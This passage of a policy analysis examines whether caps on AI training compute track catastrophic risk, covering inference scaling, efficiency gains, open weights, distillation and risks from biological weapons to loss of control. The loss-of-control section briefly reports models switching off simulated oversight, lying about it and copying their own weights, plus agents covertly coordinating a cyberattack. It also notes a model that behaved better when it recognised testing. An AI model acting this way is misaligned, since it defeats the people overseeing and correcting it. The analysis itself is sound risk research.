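Inference can also raise a model's ability permanently. Ord describes a loop in which the developer uses extra inference to get better answers from a model, then trains a new model to give answers of that quality without the extra inference. Because the new model starts from a higher level, the developer can repeat the process, perhaps without making the model any larger.

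AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, showed that a program can use inference compute to train a stronger network. It began with an untrained network. The program used the network to search through possible moves, which made its play much stronger, and then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could play at a professional level without any search.

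Training a model on its own correct solutions can overcome a limit of repeated attempts. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, more attempts won't produce a correct solution to train on. But it can train on its solutions to easier problems, and the next version may then solve the harder one occasionally. A regulator therefore can't infer from a model's zero success rate what its successors will be able to do.

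Unlike most work, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory was known to have used the full loop successfully for language models, and that it might stall quickly or need ever larger models. Developers do seem to use single steps of it. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI ran o1 many times to generate training data for o3, and Epoch AI notes that developers can train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones.

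Ruiloba Portilla's evidence is indirect. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size the standard recipe recommends, while training on more text. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of ability has fallen about 73-fold a year, although other calculations give rates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data. But developers would also want small, cheap models to serve customers, so neither trend shows that anyone is using the loop.

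A cap on training compute could cover the loop of generating data and training on it if the cap counted the inference that produces the data. Under a rule that counted only the final run, a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to generate and check examples, train on the best with 10^24 FLOP, and report only the 10^24. The EU's AI Act counts the inference, but Ord points out that oversight starts only when a company places the model on the EU market. A developer could go through the loop several times before then.

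### How much margin a cap would need

At Ruiloba Portilla's ratio of 14 to 1, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need about 3,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10^27. On most tasks, extra tokens probably can't make up for that large a gap in training compute. Epoch AI says the trade works only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude, and the science test covers just one order of magnitude. If the trade did hold that far, a task that took the stronger model a million tokens would take the weaker one 3 billion. If 50 million tokens cost $60, the most that AISI paid for a run, 3 billion would cost $3,600.

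Someone who wants a single result can afford $3,600, but a company with a million such tasks would have to pay $3.6 billion, so it would much rather have the better model. One continuous attempt of 3 billion tokens would also take almost a year at 100 tokens a second. To finish sooner, the user would have to divide the work among copies of the model, which is much harder when each step depends on the one before.

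For ordinary questions, the evidence supports a margin of about a factor of ten, so a government worried about what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do might cap training at 10^25 FLOP. If Villalobos and Atkinson are right about tasks whose solutions are easy to check, the margin for hacking might have to be a factor of a thousand. For long tasks that a small model can't do at all, extra inference compute might not help.

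Nobody has yet measured how a model well below the threshold performs on a long and dangerous task when given thousands of times the usual inference compute, which is the case that matters most for a cap. AISI's long runs used leading models. The experiments with small models used far less inference compute, mostly on tasks with automatic checks, and Ruiloba Portilla's data leave out repeated attempts.

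## How fast frontier capability becomes cheap and spreads

Even a cap with a generous margin for inference would lose that margin over time, because methods improve. An ability that takes the world's largest training run this year may take a run a sixth of that size next year. If the ability is dangerous, the danger starts with one developer, which a regulator can watch closely, and then spreads to everyone with a moderate amount of compute. Governments could concentrate on the few biggest developers first if that spread took twenty years, but if it takes months, they have to deal with smaller developers almost at once.

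### Access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) offers a simple model of how AI capabilities become cheaper and spread. As chips get cheaper, a dollar buys more compute, and as methods improve, each unit of compute yields better performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a widely used test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

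As costs fall, more developers can afford to build a model with a given ability, and every developer, including the largest, gets a better model for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect.

Suppose three developers can use up to 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP for a training run. These limits stay fixed, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of six each year. If an ability needs 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, only the largest developer has it at first.

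| Time from now | Compute needed for the ability | What the largest developer's run is worth at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

The second developer reaches the ability after about 15 months and the third after about 31. Meanwhile, the largest developer may have found new dangerous abilities that the other two can't reach. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to keep encountering most new dangers first, which supports the largest-run view. But by the third year, a regulator who watched only the leader would be missing two of the three developers with the original ability.

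The model assumes that budgets stay fixed, everyone gets new methods at the same time, and developers use only models they trained themselves. In reality, the leaders keep spending more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. If only the largest developer's compute grew that fast, it would train its next model a year from now, and the second-largest developer would match that model 26 months later. If both developers' compute grew fivefold a year, the gap would be about eight months.

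Pilz and colleagues also allow that some dangers could first appear in models trained with far less compute than the largest ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3 the same year. Similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon.

Leading developers can also lose their advantage when a task has what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Dangerous tasks may have ceilings too. If a model can already guide someone through every step of making a pathogen, a better model adds little to that danger, and any later model that reaches the ceiling is about as dangerous in this respect as the leading model.

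The leaders' head start helps mainly if someone uses it to prepare. For example, a large developer could build tools that detect cyberattacks by weaker models, and run more copies of those tools than the attackers can run of their models. Preparation won't work against every threat. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped to design. A developer also can't prepare for an ability it hasn't noticed, and it may miss some if it tests its models poorly.

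### How fast methods improve

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. To estimate it, they had to compare old and new models that had never taken the same tests, because old models score close to zero on today's tests and new ones get nearly everything right on the old tests. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
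- D is the test's difficulty.
- α sets how quickly scores on that test rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1.

Ho and colleagues used a formula in which a model scores 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which put every model on one scale. They could then estimate how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same capability.

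A single scale hides some differences. Claude models did better on a programming test than the formula predicted, and several did worse on a test that involves images. Most leading developers also keep their training compute secret, so the method relies on outside estimates, and any errors in those estimates affect its results.

Other estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. For an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP now, these rates lead to very different futures:

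| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | almost 4 years |
| 2.7-fold | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 28 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

California's yearly review of its threshold would be adequate at the slowest rate. At a sixfold yearly rate, a threshold that was right at one review would be six times too high by the next, and at a sixtyfold rate the review would be close to useless. A regulator who issued tradable allowances would have the same problem, because the same allowance would permit a more capable model each year.

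*The Closing Window* warns that small, unmonitored clusters will eventually be able to train a dangerous model, and that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could do it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. After four years of sixfold annual gains, such a cluster could match today's 10^24 FLOP run in about 14 hours, compared with nine days if the annual gains were threefold.

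Costs fall even faster because hardware also improves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from better methods, this cuts the cost of a given ability ninefold each year. At that rate, the run that Heim and Koessler priced at $70 million would cost about $7.8 million after one year and $860,000 after two. Many companies and some criminal groups could afford that, but they would also need people who know how to train such a model.

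### Leading models trained below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan disclosed in his December post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took considerably less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish published the same information that day and confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning.

Kaplan thinks better methods have driven most of the recent growth in capability. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he thinks a developer with no limits on its internal research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits the case for capping research compute better than the case for capping single runs.

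Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's threshold for a frontier model, which is awkward for existing law. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish concludes regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

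David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. He gave that figure on 30 November, four days before the disclosure, and it now looks too high for most of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's proposal would cover only large developers, which addresses part of his objection.

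*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in methods public and assumes that governments monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If leading models need less compute than the planners thought, a smaller cluster could be enough for a secret project.

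Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. He guesses that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. If newer methods cut that to a third, repeating it would still take about 10^26, and matching the latest version would take more. These numbers are guesses, but his point is sound, because Anthropic's public statement is about most of its released models, while the largest-run view is about the few largest.

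Older evidence also suggests that scale drove progress at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute for the top-scoring models rose almost 5,000-fold over the period it studied, far more than the estimated gains from methods, whether shared or proprietary. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell quickly.

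Those findings make it risky to assume that size has stopped mattering, though they don't contradict Kaplan, who is describing one company in recent years. A developer could release several very efficient models below 10^26 FLOP and still rely on a much larger run for its best one.

### More ability at the same loss

Better methods can also improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss, as the comparisons of the three Claude Sonnets and of OpenAI's o3 with GPT-4.5 showed. Anthropic calculated the capability scores in those comparisons, but Epoch AI's public index gives much the same result. On that index, the three Sonnets score 130, 134 and 142. GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 147, even though o3 has the higher loss, and the confidence intervals for those two models don't overlap.

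On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 equals about nine months of progress at the frontier, but OpenAI released the two models seven weeks apart. All three sets of scores use essentially the same method, so any fault in it would affect them all. Some of the gain comes from inference, since Epoch AI tested o3 and the newest Sonnet with long reasoning.

The figures for Anthropic's 2026 models, which 机器之心 lists, are more mixed:

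| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the index rose 4.7 points while loss hardly changed. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the index rose by almost the same amount, but loss fell more than five times as much. Opus 5.5 also scores higher than an internal model that has a lower loss. Still, the models in the table with lower loss mostly score higher, so a regulator can clearly learn something from loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's own summary, which is that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

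The lack of an upper bound affects how abilities spread. Pretraining has usually been the expensive part of making a model, and nobody has to repeat it to benefit from better reinforcement learning. If Anthropic could add ten points to the Sonnets without lowering their loss, someone else with a good pretrained model might do something similar after learning the methods. A model that looks safe when its developer publishes it may therefore become unsafe later.

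A cheap model that matches a frontier ability may also be less trustworthy. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, on four recent models of increasing size. Scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. If the pattern is real, it gives reason to worry about developers who match the leaders by applying very heavy reinforcement learning to a small pretrained model.

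### Methods that pay off only at scale

A developer may get more or less than the sixfold average gain from its compute, because many methods are scale-dependent, which means that they help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. In his invented numbers, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP, so a small laboratory would gain much less from it than the leader.

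*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds this pattern in real methods. Better methods made developers that scaled up with the frontier tens of thousands of times more efficient, while for smaller developers the gains from methods were much closer to those from better hardware. The switch to the transformer, for instance, helped more at larger scales. If that still holds, the smallest developer in the example above would wait longer than 31 months, and the sixteen unmonitored chips would need more than 14 hours.

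*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods help only if the developer has enough training compute to use them. A fixed cap on run size would then eventually stop capability from improving, however good the researchers were. Nobody thinks the real world is exactly like this, but the closer it is, the more a cap on the largest run would limit capability.

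Davidson doubts that scale-dependence is very important for his own question, whether AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion on a roughly fixed stock of chips. He imagines a company that trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so its methods seem to have become 3.3 times as efficient. A fair comparison would use the new methods at the old size of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold, and scale accounts for only a quarter of the apparent improvement.

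The correction is small because the two runs differ in size by only a factor of three. Davidson guesses that companies compare methods every few months, so their runs wouldn't grow much between comparisons. But a university group or a secret project may have a thousandth of the leader's compute, and the correction could be far larger for a gap of that size. So Davidson's argument is compatible with capability spreading slowly to very small developers, even if progress at the top is fast.

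All this favours big runs, though perhaps not only the very largest. A run somewhat below 10^26 FLOP is still enormous by most laboratories' standards, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that many of the best methods already work well at that size. Scale-dependence therefore protects much better against people with a few dozen chips than against the tenth-largest AI company.

### Open weights and distillation

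If a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with enough chips to run the model can use it without training their own. With better methods cutting the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, someone limited to a 10^22 FLOP training run would wait about five years to match today's 10^26 FLOP model. If the weights of a comparable model were published, they might be able to download it in an afternoon.

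Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. He took each major open model's score on an index of many tests and found the day when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Most of the flagship open models he lists were two to six months behind at release. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

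The lag depends on the date as well as the model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The lag also depends on the ability being measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete. Barry found a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The cybersecurity figure may be the most relevant of these to a regulator, since hacking is one of the dangers people worry about most.

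These lags all start from the release of a closed model, but developers often have stronger models in-house. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by early December, scores lower than an internal model the company had in September. A developer that tests its internal models carefully and reports the results could therefore give two months or more of extra warning before an ability becomes public.

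A three-month lag is surprisingly short if better methods are the only explanation. If methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of six each year, 93 days of progress reduces it by only 37%, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 15 months to catch up. The companies behind the best open models must therefore have fairly large budgets, unusually good methods or some other help.

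One possible source of help is distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which can be very cheap. Take the earlier example of a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters:

- Generating 10 billion tokens of answers takes about 10^22 FLOP.
- Training an existing model with a tenth as many active parameters on those answers takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.
- The total is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a seven-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

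The smaller model won't learn everything the larger one can do, and it will probably do worst on problems unlike its training examples. That may not matter much to someone interested in a single dangerous skill. Raschka's lag doesn't show how much distillation contributes, because it is based on scores and not on how developers achieved them.

Distillation still requires somebody to train the larger model first. A cap on the largest run would limit what others could copy as well as what the leader could build, which is a point in favour of the largest-run view. But once customers can use the larger model, a training cap does little to stop people from copying it. To prevent copying, the developer would have to notice that a customer was collecting answers in bulk, and a careful customer could spread the work over many accounts.

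Distillation also makes training compute totals harder to interpret. Nesov guesses that Anthropic may have distilled one of its Opus models partly from a larger Mythos model. If so, the Opus total would look low partly because it leaves out the compute used to train Mythos. Aguirre's proposed caps would count that compute, but then a model small enough to run on a phone could count as a frontier model because of the model it was distilled from.

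## Which dangers depend on one model's ability and which on the number of copies

"Catastrophic risk" covers different events. One person with a good enough model might start an epidemic, while people would gradually lose influence over their societies only if AI took over a large share of the work. A cap that reduces one of these risks may do little about the other.

### Biological weapons

Helping someone make a biological weapon doesn't take many copies of a model, as Ord points out, but the model has to be capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It also cites a trial in which people did stand-in tasks for acquiring such a weapon, and models without safeguards helped them substantially more than the internet alone did. Earlier small trials with older models had found little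 or no benefit.

These results suggest that better models give more help, but they don't measure how much more likely an attack becomes. An attacker still has to get equipment and controlled materials and do difficult practical work. The number of people with access to the model matters too. Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. That chance rises to about 10% if a better model raises each person's chance to 1%, or if the model stays the same but a hundred people try.

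Models other than the largest may also be capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the two cheaper ones, as "High capability" in biological and chemical risk. This rating is the company's judgement and doesn't measure the chance of an attack. In a 2025 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Webster and colleagues rated 23% of the best-performing specialised biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source. A new cap on the largest training run would not remove existing models or tools.

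### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a hacking test on a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in a row suggest a high success rate, though a model that succeeded only 80% of the time would do the same in about one series out of 15. The conditions also favoured the model, because the institute had switched off its cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.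 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

A model that fails this test can still be dangerous. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside evaluation, found that Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges in one set but 7 of 11 long scenarios in another. Sol also found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. The danger therefore seems to increase gradually with ability, even if a single test makes it look all-or-nothing.

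The number of copies matters once a model can do the task. At $50 each, attacks on 10,000 networks would cost $500,000, and 10,000 copies could carry them out in an afternoon. Real attacks would probably cost more, because many networks have people watching them.

Defenders can also run copies of a model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that defenders may be slower to adopt AI in critical sectors, because there is no standard way to check the quality of these tools and attackers don't need one. More total compute could therefore raise or lower the risk of cyberattack, depending on who uses it.

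Like the institute's earlier tests, this one doesn't separate the effect of training compute from that of better methods, so it supports only part of the largest-run view.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The best-known case of a strong model combined with a great deal of inference is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The problem is whether the equations for a viscous fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that they can, even if the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth outside force acts on it.

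About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents ran on an internal model "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", Axios reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

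Each agent wrote an average of about 13 million tokens, which is within the range of a single long run in AISI's tests. The number of agents working together was unusual, but they used little compute compared with a training run. If the model had 5 × 10^11 active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or an eight-hundredth of California's threshold. The true figure could be many times higher, because OpenAI didn't disclose the model's size and the agents also used compute to read messages and other material. But a cap on total compute that allowed ordinary commercial use would almost certainly allow this too.

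The result doesn't show whether the model and the number of agents were both essential, because OpenAI reported no comparison with a weaker model or fewer agents. 500 agents might have been enough, or GPT-6 Astra might have succeeded with 100,000.

In one smaller effort that OpenAI describes, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI had classed the Euler problem as easier, and it gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution to build on. Its staff also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through and passed useful ideas between groups. A fair test would run a strong model and a weaker one on the same problem, with the same amount of human help, using 100 agents and then 10,000 of each.

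The case is also easier for large groups than many dangerous projects would be. OpenAI could check the finished proof with software, which took another 17 hours. Agents working on a biological weapon would have to test their ideas in a laboratory, and 10,000 of them might spend most of their time waiting for results.

### Mass persuasion

Researchers have directly measured how training compute affects persuasion, and the effect is fairly small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared 17 models trained with different amounts of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute raised persuasiveness by about 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, the buyer in the opening case would gain about 1.6 points from having eight times as much compute.

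In the same study of 76,977 participants, conversations with AI shifted people's stated agreement with a policy position by about 12 points. If the buyer's old model produced that shift, its new one would produce a shift of about 13.6 points. A campaign could get the same total shift from the old model by reaching 14% more people.

Holding one conversation with each of 100 million people would take far less compute than a large training run. For a model with the same 5 × 10^11 parameters, a conversation of 2,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, so 100 million of them would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a five-hundredth of a training run at California's threshold. A daily conversation with each person for a year would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

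Getting all those people to talk to the model is much harder. Distributing persuasive material often costs more than producing it, and people hear opposing views too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies that investigated covert influence campaigns found little sign that people widely shared the campaigns' material. But a company whose chatbot already has hundreds of millions of users could influence many of them by changing how the model answers, without using more compute.

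Training for persuasion may also matter more than model size. Rewarding a model when it convinces people makes it more persuasive, and a developer could do this with a model well below the frontier. Limiting either the largest training run or total compute would therefore give weak protection against mass persuasion. How many people use one service and who controls its answers seem more important.

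### Losing control of a single system

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for it. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity.

Only the first condition is clearly a matter of ability. The tendency depends on how training shapes the model's goals, and more ability could make a bad tendency harder to notice. The opportunity depends largely on permissions. A model that can open cloud accounts and run code has more ways to escape than one that only answers customers' questions, even if they have the same weights. A developer could therefore increase this risk without using more compute.

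In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal at all costs have switched off simulated oversight and then lied about it, and one copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. But in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems couldn't yet work on their own for long enough, or combine the necessary skills well enough, to cause a lasting loss of control.

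That judgement is ten months old. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents communicated and collaborated before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The same month, OpenAI classed its three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity but not in AI self-improvement.

A catastrophe that needs only one sufficiently capable system best fits the view that risk scales with the largest training run. But developers rarely run just one copy of a model, and each copy is another chance for something to go wrong.

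### Independent and shared failures

Suppose each copy of a model has a chance p of failing dangerously in a given year. If n copies fail independently, the chance that at least one fails follows the same formula as repeated attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million and a million copies, the result is about 63%.

Copies of one model have the same weights, however, and therefore the same faults. If their failures coincide perfectly, the chance stays at one in a million, but every copy fails at once. The expected number of failures is one a year in both cases. Which case is worse depends on how many copies have to fail in the same year to cause a catastrophe:

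| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if failures coincide perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 8% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 1 in a million |

Independent failures are worse than failures with a shared cause if a single escaped copy can do the damage. But a takeover by a vast number of copies, as Karnofsky imagines, practically requires a shared cause.

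Real failures probably fall between the two extremes. Copies read different inputs, so a fault that only a rare input triggers would appear in a few of them at a time. But an attacker who found that input could send it to all of them.

An intermediate case is a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a hidden fault that gives each copy a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. Any one copy's chance of failing is still one in a million. With a million copies, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1%, far below the 63% for copies that fail independently. If the fault exists, though, about a thousand copies will fail.

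The simplest case for the total-compute view is that copies fail independently. Doubling the number of copies then roughly doubles the chance that at least one fails, as long as that chance is small. If all the copies fail together, extra copies don't make a failure more likely, but they can make it much more damaging.

Because copies share faults, a developer that finds a fault in one copy can fix it in all of them, which also strengthens the case for examining each model closely. This supports part of the largest-run view, though it applies just as much to a smaller model that many people use. Testing may miss the fault, since models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use.

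On the research-compute view, risk depends on the number of new models as well as the number of copies. If each new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fault that all its copies share, a developer that releases six models a year has about a 0.6% chance each year of releasing at least one with such a fault. It also has less time to test each model than if it released fewer.

Using several different models instead of one should make failures less alike, but it may help less than expected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues compared code from 12 models on 224 problems. The models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. For example, if each model were wrong 10% of the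 time, a vote among five independent models would be wrong less than 1% of the time. With less than half of that improvement, the vote would still be wrong more than 5% of the time.

Buying models from different companies doesn't eliminate shared failures either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Errors also seem to become more alike as models improve, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, so competition among the best models may not provide safety through variety. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that current tests of resistance to attack can't distinguish a diverse group of models from one with a common weakness.

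### Gradual loss of human influence

The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on how many decisions people hand over to AI, so the number of copies and the number of users both matter. Ability matters too, because AI has to seem good enough for people to rely on it, but that standard may be low. In aviation, people trusted simple automated systems too much long before language models existed.

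Most of the direct evidence concerns individuals. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, three months after clinicians began using AI, they were 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. These effects could add up as more people use AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the step from individual habits to a wider loss of human oversight "highly speculative".

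Shared errors could make the loss of influence worse without any dramatic failure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which institutions use the same model and their errors are perfectly correlated. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five reject the applicant only 0.03% of the time. If they all use one model that gives the same result for the applicant each time, all five reject the applicant 20% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a job market in which firms screen applicants with the same model or different ones.

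Screening a job application takes very little compute, so a single model could make decisions about millions of people on a modest number of chips. A government would learn more by asking which institutions rely on a model, and whether people can appeal its decisions to a human, than by counting FLOP.

### The dangers compared

The table shows whether each judgement is based mainly on measurement or on argument. Most of the measurements come from tests or simulations, and only the persuasion study isolates the effect of training compute.

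| Danger | One model's ability | Number of copies | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Matters a lot (measured on stand-in tasks) | Matters little (argued) | Matters a lot (argued) |
| Cyberattack | Matters a lot (measured in simulations) | Multiplies both attacks and defences (argued) | Matters (argued) |
| Mass persuasion | Rises slowly with training compute (measured) | Matters little (argued) | Matters most (argued) |
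| Loss of control over one system | Matters a lot (argued, with some laboratory evidence) | Adds chances of failure unless failures coincide (argued) | Matters less than the system's permissions (argued) |
| Gradual loss of influence | Must be good enough for people to rely on (argued) | Matters a lot (argued) | Matters a lot (argued, with measurements of individuals) |

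## What trading allowances does to risk under each view

Different dangers depend on different things, so one sale of allowances can reduce some and increase others. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers illustrates which rise and which fall. Neither of the published trading schemes includes a model like this.

Suppose n holders use c₁, c₂, …, cₙ FLOP in a year, and a cap fixes the total, C. A trade changes the individual amounts but not C. What it does to risk depends on which formula is right:

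- **Largest run:** risk depends on the biggest of the c's.
- **Total compute:** risk depends only on C.
- **Separate risks:** total risk is h(c₁) + h(c₂) + … + h(cₙ), where h(c) is the risk from one holder with c FLOP.

If the largest run sets the risk, a concentrating trade (a sale from a smaller holder to a larger one) is dangerous when it increases the size of the largest run. A sale from the tenth-largest holder to the fifth-largest usually doesn't change the risk. If only total compute matters, no trade changes the risk, and the government can focus on setting the right cap. The formula for separate risks suits dangers that each developer can cause alone, such as losing control of a model or letting someone steal it. For those dangers, the effect of a trade depends on the shape of h.

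### How the risk curve bends

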